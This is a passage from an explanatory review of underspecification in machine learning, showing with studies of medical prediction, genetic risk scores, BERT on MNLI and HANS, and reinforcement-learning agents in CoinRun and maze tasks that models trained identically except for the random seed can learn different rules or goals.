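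A developer who compares one run of a new method with one run of an old one can therefore mistake a lucky seed for progress. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculated how large a lead has to be before it is convincing. Let SE be the uncertainty in the difference between methods A and B that comes from the limited number of test patients, and let δ be the standard deviation between seeds for each method. The total uncertainty is then

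√(SE² + δ_A² + δ_B²).

Adding test patients reduces SE but not the other two terms. If both values of δ are 0.01, the total can't fall below 0.014. So even with unlimited test patients, one method has to lead by about 0.023 (1.645 × 0.014) before the chance that the other is really as good or better drops below 5%. Sanchez and colleagues found that with test sets of realistic size, the lead has to exceed 0.03.

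They chose 0.01 as a mid-range value from earlier experiments with 16 to 188 test cases, in which the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. With so few test cases, part of the spread between seeds is the kind of chance variation that Jordan subtracted from the CIFAR-10 scores. The formula counts some of it twice, because SE already includes it. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on large test sets overall, though perhaps not within subgroups of patients.

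### Predicting kidney injury from health records

Hospital records contain information about both the patient's body, such as the level of creatinine in the blood, and the hospital's routine. A blood test at three in the morning may mean a doctor was worried. A model that uses the timing of tests to predict illness could do well at the hospitals where it was trained and badly at a hospital with a different routine.

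D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification in models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. They trained fifteen recurrent neural networks, which read a record event by event and keep a running summary of it. All fifteen scored within a narrow range on held-out records. The researchers then shifted the time of day of events in the test records and removed laboratory tests. Changing the recorded times does not change the patient's kidneys, so the predictions of a model that relied only on the patient's physical condition would hardly change.

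The networks' overall scores stayed close together after the alterations. Within each part of the day, the spread grew from about 1.2 points to between 1.6 and 2.0. The seed is not responsible for all of this spread, because the fifteen networks used three different designs for the part that stores the summary.

Predictions for individual patients differed more. D'Amour and colleagues compared two networks with the same design but different seeds. They counted the times the alterations flipped a network's prediction from "at risk" to "not at risk", or the reverse. The number of flips in each direction depended on the seed, and the two networks' predictions mostly flipped for different patients or at different moments.

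The small overlap is weaker evidence than it seems that the two networks use the timing and choice of tests differently. Suppose both networks warn the doctor at any risk above 50%, and the altered clock lowers every risk estimate by two percentage points in both. Only patients with an estimate between 50% and 52% would lose their warning. Because the networks' estimates for any one patient differ slightly, these would be largely different patients, even though both networks use the clock in the same way. The unequal numbers of flips in each direction are better evidence of a difference, but they come from a single pair of networks. Either way, whether a patient near the threshold gets a warning depends on the seed and on the hospital's schedule.

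D'Amour and colleagues also retrained networks without the time of day, which is only possible once somebody has identified it as a problem.

### Genetic risk scores

The ambiguity is easiest to explain in the genetic models, which are not neural networks at all. A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants, or places where people's DNA differs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ.

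Here xⱼ is the number of copies of variant j that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and wⱼ is a weight estimated from data. D'Amour and colleagues used the records of British participants in UK Biobank, a large health database, to build scores for the pressure inside the eye, a risk factor for glaucoma. They then tested the scores on the non-British participants.

People inherit DNA in long stretches, so variants that lie close together usually occur together, and the count of one almost determines the count of the other. If one variant affects eye pressure and its neighbor has no effect, both will predict eye pressure about equally well. Geneticists therefore group correlated variants and include only one from each group in the score. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 different scores by varying which variant they chose from each group, and all of the scores did about equally well on British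 participants.

Whether a genetic score uses a variant that affects eye pressure or a harmless one correlated with it matters in other populations, because the correlation can differ there. If the correlation is r, the harmless variant can capture at most r² of the variation that the causal variant explains. With an r of 0.98 among British people, that is 96%, and the missing 4% of what is usually a tiny effect is hard to detect. If r is only 0.6 in another population, the harmless variant captures at most 36% there, while the causal variant may work as well as before. A score with many harmless variants could therefore do much worse in that population than one that happens to include the causal variants.

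Across the 1,000 scores, the correlation between performance on British and on non-British participants was 0.135, so performance on the British data accounted for about 2% of the variation in performance on the others. As with the ImageNet runs, a low correlation was to be expected because the scores performed almost equally well on the British data. Even so, someone choosing among the scores would have almost no guidance from the British results about which would work best for non-British participants.

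This experiment has two advantages over the imaging studies. It includes many more models, and geneticists understand its mechanism well. But the 1,000 scores did not come from rerunning one pipeline with new seeds. Geneticists usually pick the representatives by a fixed rule, which gives the same score every time it is applied to the same data. The experiment therefore measures how much linear models of one class can differ while fitting the British data about equally well, as a Rashomon set does.

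## Do identically trained language models learn the same grammar?

A language model can rely on the word overlap between two sentences instead of their meaning. A well-studied example comes from natural-language inference, a task in which a model receives two sentences, called the premise and the hypothesis. The correct output is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" otherwise. For instance, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". If the premise says that somebody lives in Carrollton, the hypothesis that they have a house there is neutral, because they may or may not have one.

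The usual training set for this task is MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from ten kinds of American English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls, and paid people to write three hypotheses for each premise, one for each label. This produced about 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training.

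McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks were getting many MNLI pairs right by using shortcuts, rules that work on the training distribution but aren't the ones the designers intended. They built a stress test, HANS, around three of them. Under the lexical overlap shortcut, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor". Under the subsequence shortcut, a premise entails any unbroken string of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the constituent shortcut, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

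HANS contains 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence templates. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the templates, where the hypothesis follows from the premise, and the wrong answer in the other half. HANS treats "contradiction" and "neutral" as a single answer, "not entailed", so random guessing would score 50%. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of the pairs. Paid online workers averaged 76% and did about equally well whichever answer was correct, so the shortcuts probably don't explain their mistakes.

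MNLI contains very little evidence against the shortcuts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261, less than 0.07% of the training set, that contradict it. If contradicting pairs are equally rare among the 9,815 pairs used for validation, always following the shortcut would cause a model to get only six or seven of them wrong, lowering its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. That model and one that handled these pairs correctly could therefore both belong to the near-optimal set.

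### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT-base on MNLI. BERT-base is the smaller version of BERT, a language model that Google had pre-trained on Wikipedia and books by having it fill in missing words. Every copy started from the same pre-trained weights and went through the training pairs three times. The copies differed only in the order of the pairs and in the starting weights of the classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three labels.

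All 100 runs scored about 84% on the MNLI validation pairs, but their scores on simple subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19%. In a swap, the premise might be that the doctor visited the lawyer and the hypothesis that the lawyer visited the doctor. Earlier experiments had found similar ranges on artificial tasks, but their training data left out the decisive examples on purpose, whereas MNLI is a collection of ordinary English that nobody had designed to be ambiguous.

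The correct answer to every swap is "not entailed", so a run's accuracy on swaps is the share of them that it rejects. Random guessing would reject about half. The worst run accepted every swap, which is too consistent to be guessing and is what the lexical overlap shortcut would produce. The best run rejected 66% of the swaps, but anyone who can tell a subject from an object would reject them all. The runs therefore differed in how closely they followed the shortcut, and none of them had fully learned the grammatical rule. All 100 runs accepted at least 93% of the lexical overlap pairs in which the hypothesis does follow, so the high scorers were not just rejecting more pairs of every kind.

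The table gives accuracy in percent for the six main categories of HANS.

| Shortcut | Correct answer | Lowest run | Average | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Entailed | 93 | 96 | 98 | 1 |
| Subsequence | Entailed | 98 | 99 | 100 | Under 1 |
| Constituent | Entailed | 96 | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| Lexical overlap | Not entailed | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| Subsequence | Not entailed | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
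| Constituent | Not entailed | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |

McCoy and colleagues describe performance as reasonably consistent across runs in every category except lexical overlap pairs that are not entailed. This is fair for the averages, but each category combines five templates, and results can differ considerably between them. One template in the constituent category has premises such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", from which it does not follow that the senators ran. Accuracy on this template ranged from 14% to 70%, but the category average hides most of this variation because nearly all runs failed on some of the other constituent templates. The lexical overlap category varied most, yet no run scored above 4% on its passive sentences.

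### What the runs had in common

On ordinary MNLI sentence pairs, the runs had similar scores and mostly gave the same answers. On average, two runs agreed on the label for 93.1% of the validation pairs and disagreed on 6.9%. With error rates of about 16%, they could have disagreed on as many as 32%, according to the limit that Marx and colleagues proved.

All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on 526. A typical run made about 1,550 errors, so roughly a third of its errors were common to all 100. Some of the 526 pairs arguably have the wrong label. Others require counting, or knowledge such as the length of a forearm. A few look like natural versions of the HANS swaps. In one, the premise is that a man left one horse behind and borrowed another, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses' names.

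All the runs also did poorly on much of HANS. On average, they rejected only 5% of the subsequence pairs and 13% of the constituent pairs that they should have rejected. This does not look like a structural failure, because a model with the correct grammar would have scored at least as well on MNLI. In earlier work, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to BERT's training set. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% without the extra pairs.

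That experiment doesn't show how much grammar BERT learned from the extra pairs, since it could have memorized the templates. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen left some templates out of the added data, BERT still handled a number of them correctly. But it got every entailed passive sentence wrong, probably because all the passives in the added data had the answer "not entailed". Still, BERT could get HANS right while staying accurate on MNLI. The original runs shared an inductive bias toward the shortcuts, and MNLI contained too few counterexamples to overcome it.

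### Why the swaps dominate the headline

The 1,000 swaps all come from one template and a limited vocabulary, so they are nearly the same question asked 1,000 times. If a network's outputs for these sentences lie near the boundary between two labels, a small shift can change hundreds of its answers at once. The same shift would change far fewer answers to 1,000 unrelated questions.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured this effect with ten runs of BERT-base. Accuracy on all of HANS had a standard deviation of 1.51 percentage points. They calculated, as Jordan later did for images, how much variation there would be if errors on different examples were independent, and got only 0.10 points. The sentence pairs whose answers changed together tended to come from the same template.

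The spread between runs therefore depends heavily on how much of the test is averaged. Zhou and colleagues' best and worst runs differed by about four points on HANS as a whole, while the 100 runs had a 66-point range on swaps. A wider range is likely with ten times as many runs, but most of the difference comes from looking at one template instead of 30. Even the most variable category, with a standard deviation of 12 points, adds only about two points to the standard deviation of the overall score, because it makes up a sixth of the test.

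Scores varied much less on tests made from natural text. Zhou and colleagues used two sets of pairs that require reasoning about quantities. The ten runs' scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points on pairs generated by fixed rules, but only 0.7 on pairs taken from real sources, hardly more than the 0.6 that independent errors would produce. HANS is therefore a sensitive test of whether two runs follow different rules, but it gives a poor estimate of how often their answers would differ on unfamiliar text written by people.

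### Changing the pre-training seed

McCoy, Min and Linzen started all 100 of their runs from the same pre-trained weights, and they expected more variation if pre-training were repeated as well. D'Amour and colleagues did repeat it, pre-training BERT-large (340 million weights) five times with different seeds and fine-tuning each resulting model 20 times on MNLI. The 100 fine-tuned models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on test pairs from the same kinds of text as the training data, and between 83.8% and 84.7% on pairs from other kinds.

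They then ran HANS and StressTest, a collection of tests that mostly alter MNLI pairs, for example by adding spelling mistakes or the meaningless phrase "and true is true". On most of these tests, accuracy varied substantially more than on MNLI. Both seeds contributed. D'Amour and colleagues compared the variation between the five pre-trained models with the variation among fine-tunings of the same one, using a ratio called the F statistic. It would be about 1 if the pre-training seed made no difference. With 20 fine-tunings per pre-trained model, the share of the variance that comes from pre-training is roughly

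(F − 1) / (F − 1 + 20).

F was 4.95 for HANS, so the pre-training seed accounts for about a sixth of the variance and the fine-tuning seed for most of the rest. For one of the spelling tests, F was 25.1, so the pre-training seed accounts for a little over half. Five pre-trained models are too few for a precise estimate, but the results suggest that different behaviors become fixed at different stages of training.

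MNLI accuracy barely predicted which models would do well on HANS, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.27). Noise in the test scores could explain the similar result for ImageNet, but it is a less convincing explanation here. In Zhou and colleagues' ten runs of BERT-base, real differences between the runs accounted for a little under half of the variance in MNLI scores. If BERT-large is similar, a perfect underlying relationship would still produce a correlation of about 0.67, well above the top of that interval.

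MNLI accuracy also correlated only weakly with results on most of the StressTest collection, though the correlations reached 0.40 and 0.43 on the two spelling tests. Choosing the model with the best MNLI score would have given a developer some robustness to spelling mistakes but probably none to the shortcuts HANS tests for. The StressTest results would not have helped much in choosing a model for HANS either, since their correlations with HANS results were all between about −0.1 and 0.2.

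### Gender and occupation

Some shortcuts matter outside grammar. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the same five pre-trained models, again 20 times each, to rate how similar two sentences are. Each fine-tuned model compared a sentence about a doctor, for example, with the same sentence about a woman and the same sentence about a man. The researchers calculated the difference between the two similarity ratings, repeated this for many occupations, and measured how the differences correlated with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. A model that ignored gender would show no correlation.

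The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although their ratings agreed about equally well with human ratings. In a second task, models had to identify the person a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, but on sentences designed to reveal a reliance on gender, the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier comparison of very different pronoun systems found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seeds had about as much effect as changing the type of system.

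The pre-training seed accounted for roughly 30% of the variance in these correlations for sentence similarity and 26% for pronouns, by the same calculation as for HANS. More accurate models did not clearly rely more on gender. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gender measure was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns, and both intervals reached zero.

All 100 models showed a positive correlation in both tasks, so the training procedure produced the association every time, and the seeds affected how closely it followed the employment figures. However, a model can have a high correlation even if changing the gender hardly alters its ratings, because correlation measures only how well the ratings line up with the statistics.

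To study pre-training without fine-tuning, D'Amour and colleagues tested the five pre-trained models on StereoSet, where a model scores different ways of completing a text, some of which match a social stereotype. The overall score rises with sensible completions and falls with a consistent preference for stereotypes. The five models differed only in their seed, but their scores were up to 3.35 points apart. That range was larger than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, even though those six differed in size, design and training data.

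Five pre-training seeds are a small sample. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pre-trained BERT-base 25 times and released all the models. For a pronoun task, they kept each pre-trained model fixed and trained five small classifiers on top of it with different seeds. Accuracy was about 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, whichever model they used, but the correlation with employment statistics varied from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that variation came from training the classifiers, but Sellam and colleagues attribute a large part to the pre-training seed. A researcher who tested only one of the 25 models could have concluded that BERT relies heavily on gender stereotypes or that it hardly does.

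### Larger models and longer training

BERT dates from 2018, and its trouble with swapped subjects and objects did not last long. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same design but was pre-trained on about ten times as much data. Most of the work dates from around 2020. The table shows median accuracy in percent over six runs with different seeds and learning rates, after one or six passes through the MNLI training set. The last two columns cover the lexical overlap part of HANS.

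| Model | Passes | MNLI | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

RoBERTa-large came close to solving this part of HANS with no special training data, averaging about 96% across the two columns. Longer training barely helped BERT-base tell the two kinds of pair apart. The model rejected many more of the pairs it should have rejected, but also many more of those it should have accepted, so its average rose only from about 50% to 53%, still close to chance. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) also found that the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT did better on HANS than the base versions, and that the improvement required longer fine-tuning.

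Progress was slower for models without fine-tuning. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that HANS was still challenging for a model with 530 billion weights that was given only a few solved examples in its prompt. Its performance depended on how closely those examples resembled the test pairs, though greater size and more pre-training seemed to reduce this dependence.

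A model's average score can rise without its runs agreeing more. Bandel and colleagues report medians, which can hide a wide spread, but Zhou and colleagues measured the spread across ten seeds for each model. Average accuracy on all of HANS rose from 62.3% for BERT-base to 72.4% for BERT-large, while the standard deviation went from 1.5 to 1.8 points. RoBERTa-large averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points, the same standard deviation as the smaller RoBERTa-base. With ten runs per model, differences in standard deviation this small could easily be due to chance, so these results give no clear sign that size alone made the runs more alike.

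How much runs differ also depends on how hard the test is for the model. ESIM, a network from before BERT, averaged 49.9% on HANS with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, because nearly every run accepted nearly every pair. Runs that all pass a test will agree just as closely. BERT-base's runs differed on the swaps because the model was between these two extremes, and a stronger model may be in the same position on a harder test. On StressTest's numerical reasoning pairs, RoBERTa-large averaged 61% and BERT-base 39%, but RoBERTa-large varied more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points compared with 3.8.

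## Do identically trained reinforcement-learning agents pursue different goals?

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of labeled examples. The network, called an agent, chooses actions in an environment such as a video game, and the training program adjusts the agent's weights so that it becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher reward. Developers often generate many thousands of game levels at random, so that the agent has to learn the game rather than memorize one level.

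Agents with different goals can earn exactly the same reward in all of those levels. If a coin always lies at the right-hand end, an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads right will make the same moves. The reward gives no basis for favoring either agent, so both belong to the near-optimal set. They behave differently only when the coin is somewhere else.

A few exceptions among the training levels may not change this. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, considered training sets in which the two goals call for different behavior in a share α of the levels. Let the total reward in each level lie between 0 and 1. An agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal still gets the highest possible reward in the ordinary levels and loses at most 1 in each exceptional level, so

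average reward lost ≤ α.

If 1% of the levels are exceptions, the agent loses at most 0.01. Training rarely finds the best agent, and if it stops within 0.01 of the maximum, it can produce an agent with the wrong goal. The proof shows only that this is possible. How often it happens depends on inductive bias, which the proof does not cover.

### Failing, and succeeding at the wrong thing

In a new setting, some agents stop doing anything sensible, while others keep their skills but use them to pursue an unintended goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports both kinds of failure in an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. During training, a partner bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got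 stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it moved skillfully around the obstacles, followed the new partner and repeatedly lost points, although its inputs included those losses. It scored lower than it would have by doing nothing or moving at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

Shah and colleagues define a goal by behavior, so an agent has a goal if its actions amount to performing some task well, whether or not the network represents that task internally. They treat a failure in a new setting as one of goals rather than capability only if the agent could still do the intended task there, at least after a little further training.

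Langosco, Koch and colleagues, who ran the first experiments on the problem, proposed a statistical definition of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable the path would be if the agent had only a fixed set of reactions. On a simple grid, a path straight to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 6.7% for a path that mostly wandered at random. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, so the result supports the definition but is not evidence about trained agents. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

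### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

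An agent that heads for the end often hits the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. To find out how much coin collection is accidental, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin less often when it was visible, so seeing it had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten seeds, and their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

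Langosco and colleagues report that the unintended behavior, heading right instead of toward the coin, was consistent across random seeds. Heading for the coin would have earned just as much reward in training, so the consistency suggests a shared inductive bias toward heading right rather than a structural failure.

"Heading right" is only one of several goals that fit the training levels. The agent's network has two outputs: the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was in view. Langosco and colleagues then replaced the wall at the end with one the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor continued through the wall each of the 114 times the agent reached it. The actor and critic had therefore learned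 different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same levels.

### How many exceptions are enough?

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, the smallest share they tried, greatly reduced how often the agents missed the coin and went to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins over the last fifth of each training level. Their agents learned to collect coins anywhere, including in the first four fifths, where they had never seen one.

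In other environments, agents need more exceptional levels, where the intended and unintended goals differ, to learn the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of maze, with the share of these levels ranging from 0.001% to 10%. In the first maze, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, agents pursued the unintended goal of going to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In the second maze, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough to prevent this kind of failure. In the third, the agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for the chests. Keys are scarce in most training levels, so collecting as many as possible works well there. Agents kept collecting too many when keys were plentiful, unless keys were also plentiful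 in about 10% of the training levels.

In the levels that separate the two goals, these agents scored poorly on the intended goal but highly on the unintended one, so they remained competent but pursued the wrong goal. An agent that heads for the corner loses some reward whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the training levels slightly favored the intended goal, but the inductive bias was strong enough to outweigh this. The published curves average over seeds (eight in the corner maze), so they show where the typical run changes its behavior but not how much individual runs differ.

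Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed individual runs in a version of the corner task without the inner walls. They placed the cheese at random in 40% to 70% of levels and trained 14 or 15 agents with each of twelve combinations of settings. The agents typically began by moving up or left at random. Many then learned to go to the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way, and later to go straight to the cheese. The timing varied between seeds, and with one combination of settings, some but not all runs skipped the corner-seeking stage.

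Stopping two of these runs at the same moment could therefore produce agents with different goals. But this would not be underspecification, because the goals require different behavior in so many of the training levels that the corner-seeking agent would have a visibly lower training score.

### A yellow line or a yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so both color and shape identified the goal. They then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where the red line blocked the way. If the designers had wanted the agent to collect lines, this was goal misgeneralization. Runs with different seeds again behaved alike.

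*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined this experiment in much more detail and found a weakness. The software shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about 20%. An agent that picks the gem when it can't see the line has not shown a preference for color over shape.

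They therefore built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares with no dead ends, in which both objects were always visible and had pure, matching colors. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than ten million episodes.

The experiment measured capability and preference separately. Capability was the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Preference was the share of episodes in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for a visible line stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so 80% counted as a full preference. Each agent was tested on 1,000 levels per pair of objects. Chance would add at most 1.6 percentage points to the standard deviation of a measured preference,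 according to the noise bound used for the image classifiers.

| Training object | Background | Agents | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | 100 | Most chose a yellow gem over a red line, but they split between a green line and the gem |
| Yellow line | Black | 100 | Roughly even split between a red line and a green line |
| Yellow line | Gray | 100 | Red and green lines gave similar results, but more agents lost capability |
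| Red line | Gray | 100 | More agents lost capability |
| Red line | Black | 100 | Roughly even split between a yellow line and a red gem |
| White line | Black | 512 | About ten agents with unusual behavior |

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave the 100 agents a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. A researcher who ran only this test would conclude that the training procedure produces agents that follow color. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line while others still chose the gem, and most remained capable. In this second test, the seed alone determined which object a capable agent went to. Retraining would probably reproduce the preference for the gem over a red line, but it could reverse the choice between the gem and a green line.

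### Seeing yellow as red plus green

Ramanauskas and Şimşek begin their explanation with how computers store images. An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so a yellow line on a black background appears in both the red and green grids. An agent can find the line every time using only one of them.

An agent that uses only the green grid cannot distinguish a green line from the yellow line it saw in training. A yellow gem looks equally bright to it but has a different shape, so the agent may well choose the green line over the gem. It cannot see a red line at all, so it will choose a yellow gem over a red line. For an agent that uses only the red grid, the two cases are reversed. An apparent preference for color or shape may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of grid.

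The backgrounds could explain why agents disagreed about green lines but mostly agreed about red ones. The maze's textures differ in brightness across the red, green and blue channels, so objects are easier to detect in some channels than in others. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. Given a choice between a red and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

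If the explanation is right, agents that choose green lines over red ones should also choose yellow gems over red lines. They tended to, but the first preference explained only 56% of the variance in the second. Agent-8894 (numbered by its seed) was an exception, preferring the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel would have chosen the gem, so this one had probably also learned something about shape.

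Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no ambiguity in the agents that learned to find a red line on a black background, because a red line appears in only one channel. Yet when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose the line and half the gem. The yellow line looks the same as the training object in the red channel, but it also appears in the green channel, where the agents had never seen a goal object. Perhaps the runs respond differently to that unfamiliar signal, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain the result. The choice of channel accounts for much of the variation between seeds, but not all of it.

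### One agent in 512

The largest experiment used a white line, which appears in all three channels and so gives agents more ways to solve the task. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents, changing only the seed, and tested each on eleven pairs of objects. They searched the results for outliers and listed ten.

Several of the ten fit the channel explanation. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored blue, the only channel in which the two colors differ. Agent-1278 and Agent-410 both very strongly preferred blue lines, but only Agent-1278 lost its capability when the choice was between red and green. Neither Agent-2505 nor Agent-9986 had a color preference, but Agent-2505 was highly capable in every test, while Agent-9986 did much worse on lines that appeared in only one channel. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement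 when both lines were red, green or blue, and strongly preferred purple lines. Agent-9510 lost much of its capability when the maze contained two white lines, although each was identical to its training object. Agent-6406 seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its preferences were so slight that Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed this to chance.

The tenth, Agent-439, was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An agent that relied entirely on the blue channel would make the same choice, because a yellow line contains no blue, but nobody has established how Agent-439 works. Its preference is too strong to be noise in the test, but measuring 512 agents in 22 ways is bound to turn up some extreme cases, and Agent-439 may be at one end of a continuous range rather than a separate kind of agent.

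With only one case in 512, the true rate of such agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If it is 1 in 512, there is an 82% chance that none will appear among 100 seeds and a 98% chance that none will appear among ten. Most studies of goal misgeneralization use about ten seeds, which is enough to find an unintended goal that most runs share but not a rare one. A developer who trains only once cannot tell from that run how typical it is.

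### Is the maze too simple?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their maze may not be varied enough for agents to learn any meaningful generalization. Each agent trained on a single object of one color and shape, and could succeed by moving toward a bright patch in one channel. Saying that such an agent aims to reach lines, or yellow things, may overstate what it has learned. Real images rarely contain pure colors, so this ambiguity might not arise in them. The experiment is good evidence that the seed can reverse a capable agent's choice, but weak evidence about how often this happens when training is more varied.

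Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used more varied objects. They trained twelve agents in 8 × 8 mazes, each to reach an object with a different combination of color and shape, then trained copies of these agents in a second stage with another object, for a total of 108 agents. They tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including objects with colors or shapes that no agent had trained on.

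The training mazes had contained only one object each, so the reward had never favored one object over another. Even so, the agents' choices followed a pattern. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A first) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

The scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs and then used to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. No set of scores could have predicted the agents' choices this accurately if they had chosen erratically.

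Shape usually influenced these agents more than color did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. Object size may be part of the reason. In the levels that Ramanauskas and Şimşek sampled from the original maze, a visible line or gem was only one to four pixels in size, which leaves little shape to learn. Earlier training also affected the agents' preferences, and they continued to favor features of their first object after learning to reach a second.

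Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they could not measure the seed's effect directly. But they built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone, using 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents. Even when they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages well. This would hardly be possible if the seed determined most of the choices, though the model still makes some errors, so an occasional agent like Agent-439 remains possible.

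## What decides which rule a training run settles on?

The maze experiments show that a seed can change which object an agent goes to, but they don't explain how, because nobody can calculate in advance what networks like these will learn. D'Amour and colleagues therefore also analyzed a much simpler network, where this can be calculated.

### A network simple enough to solve

The network takes d numbers as input and passes them through N hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The network's output is a weighted sum of what the units produce:

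f(x) = θ · σ(Wx)

W holds the weights between the inputs and the hidden units, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and θ holds the output weights. The computer draws W at random and never changes it, so training adjusts only θ, and the draw of W serves as the random seed. The correct answer is always y = a · x, where a is a fixed list of coefficients, and the training data contain n noiseless examples.

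If the network has more hidden units than examples, infinitely many choices of θ fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights step by step, arrives at the smallest of them if it starts from θ = 0:

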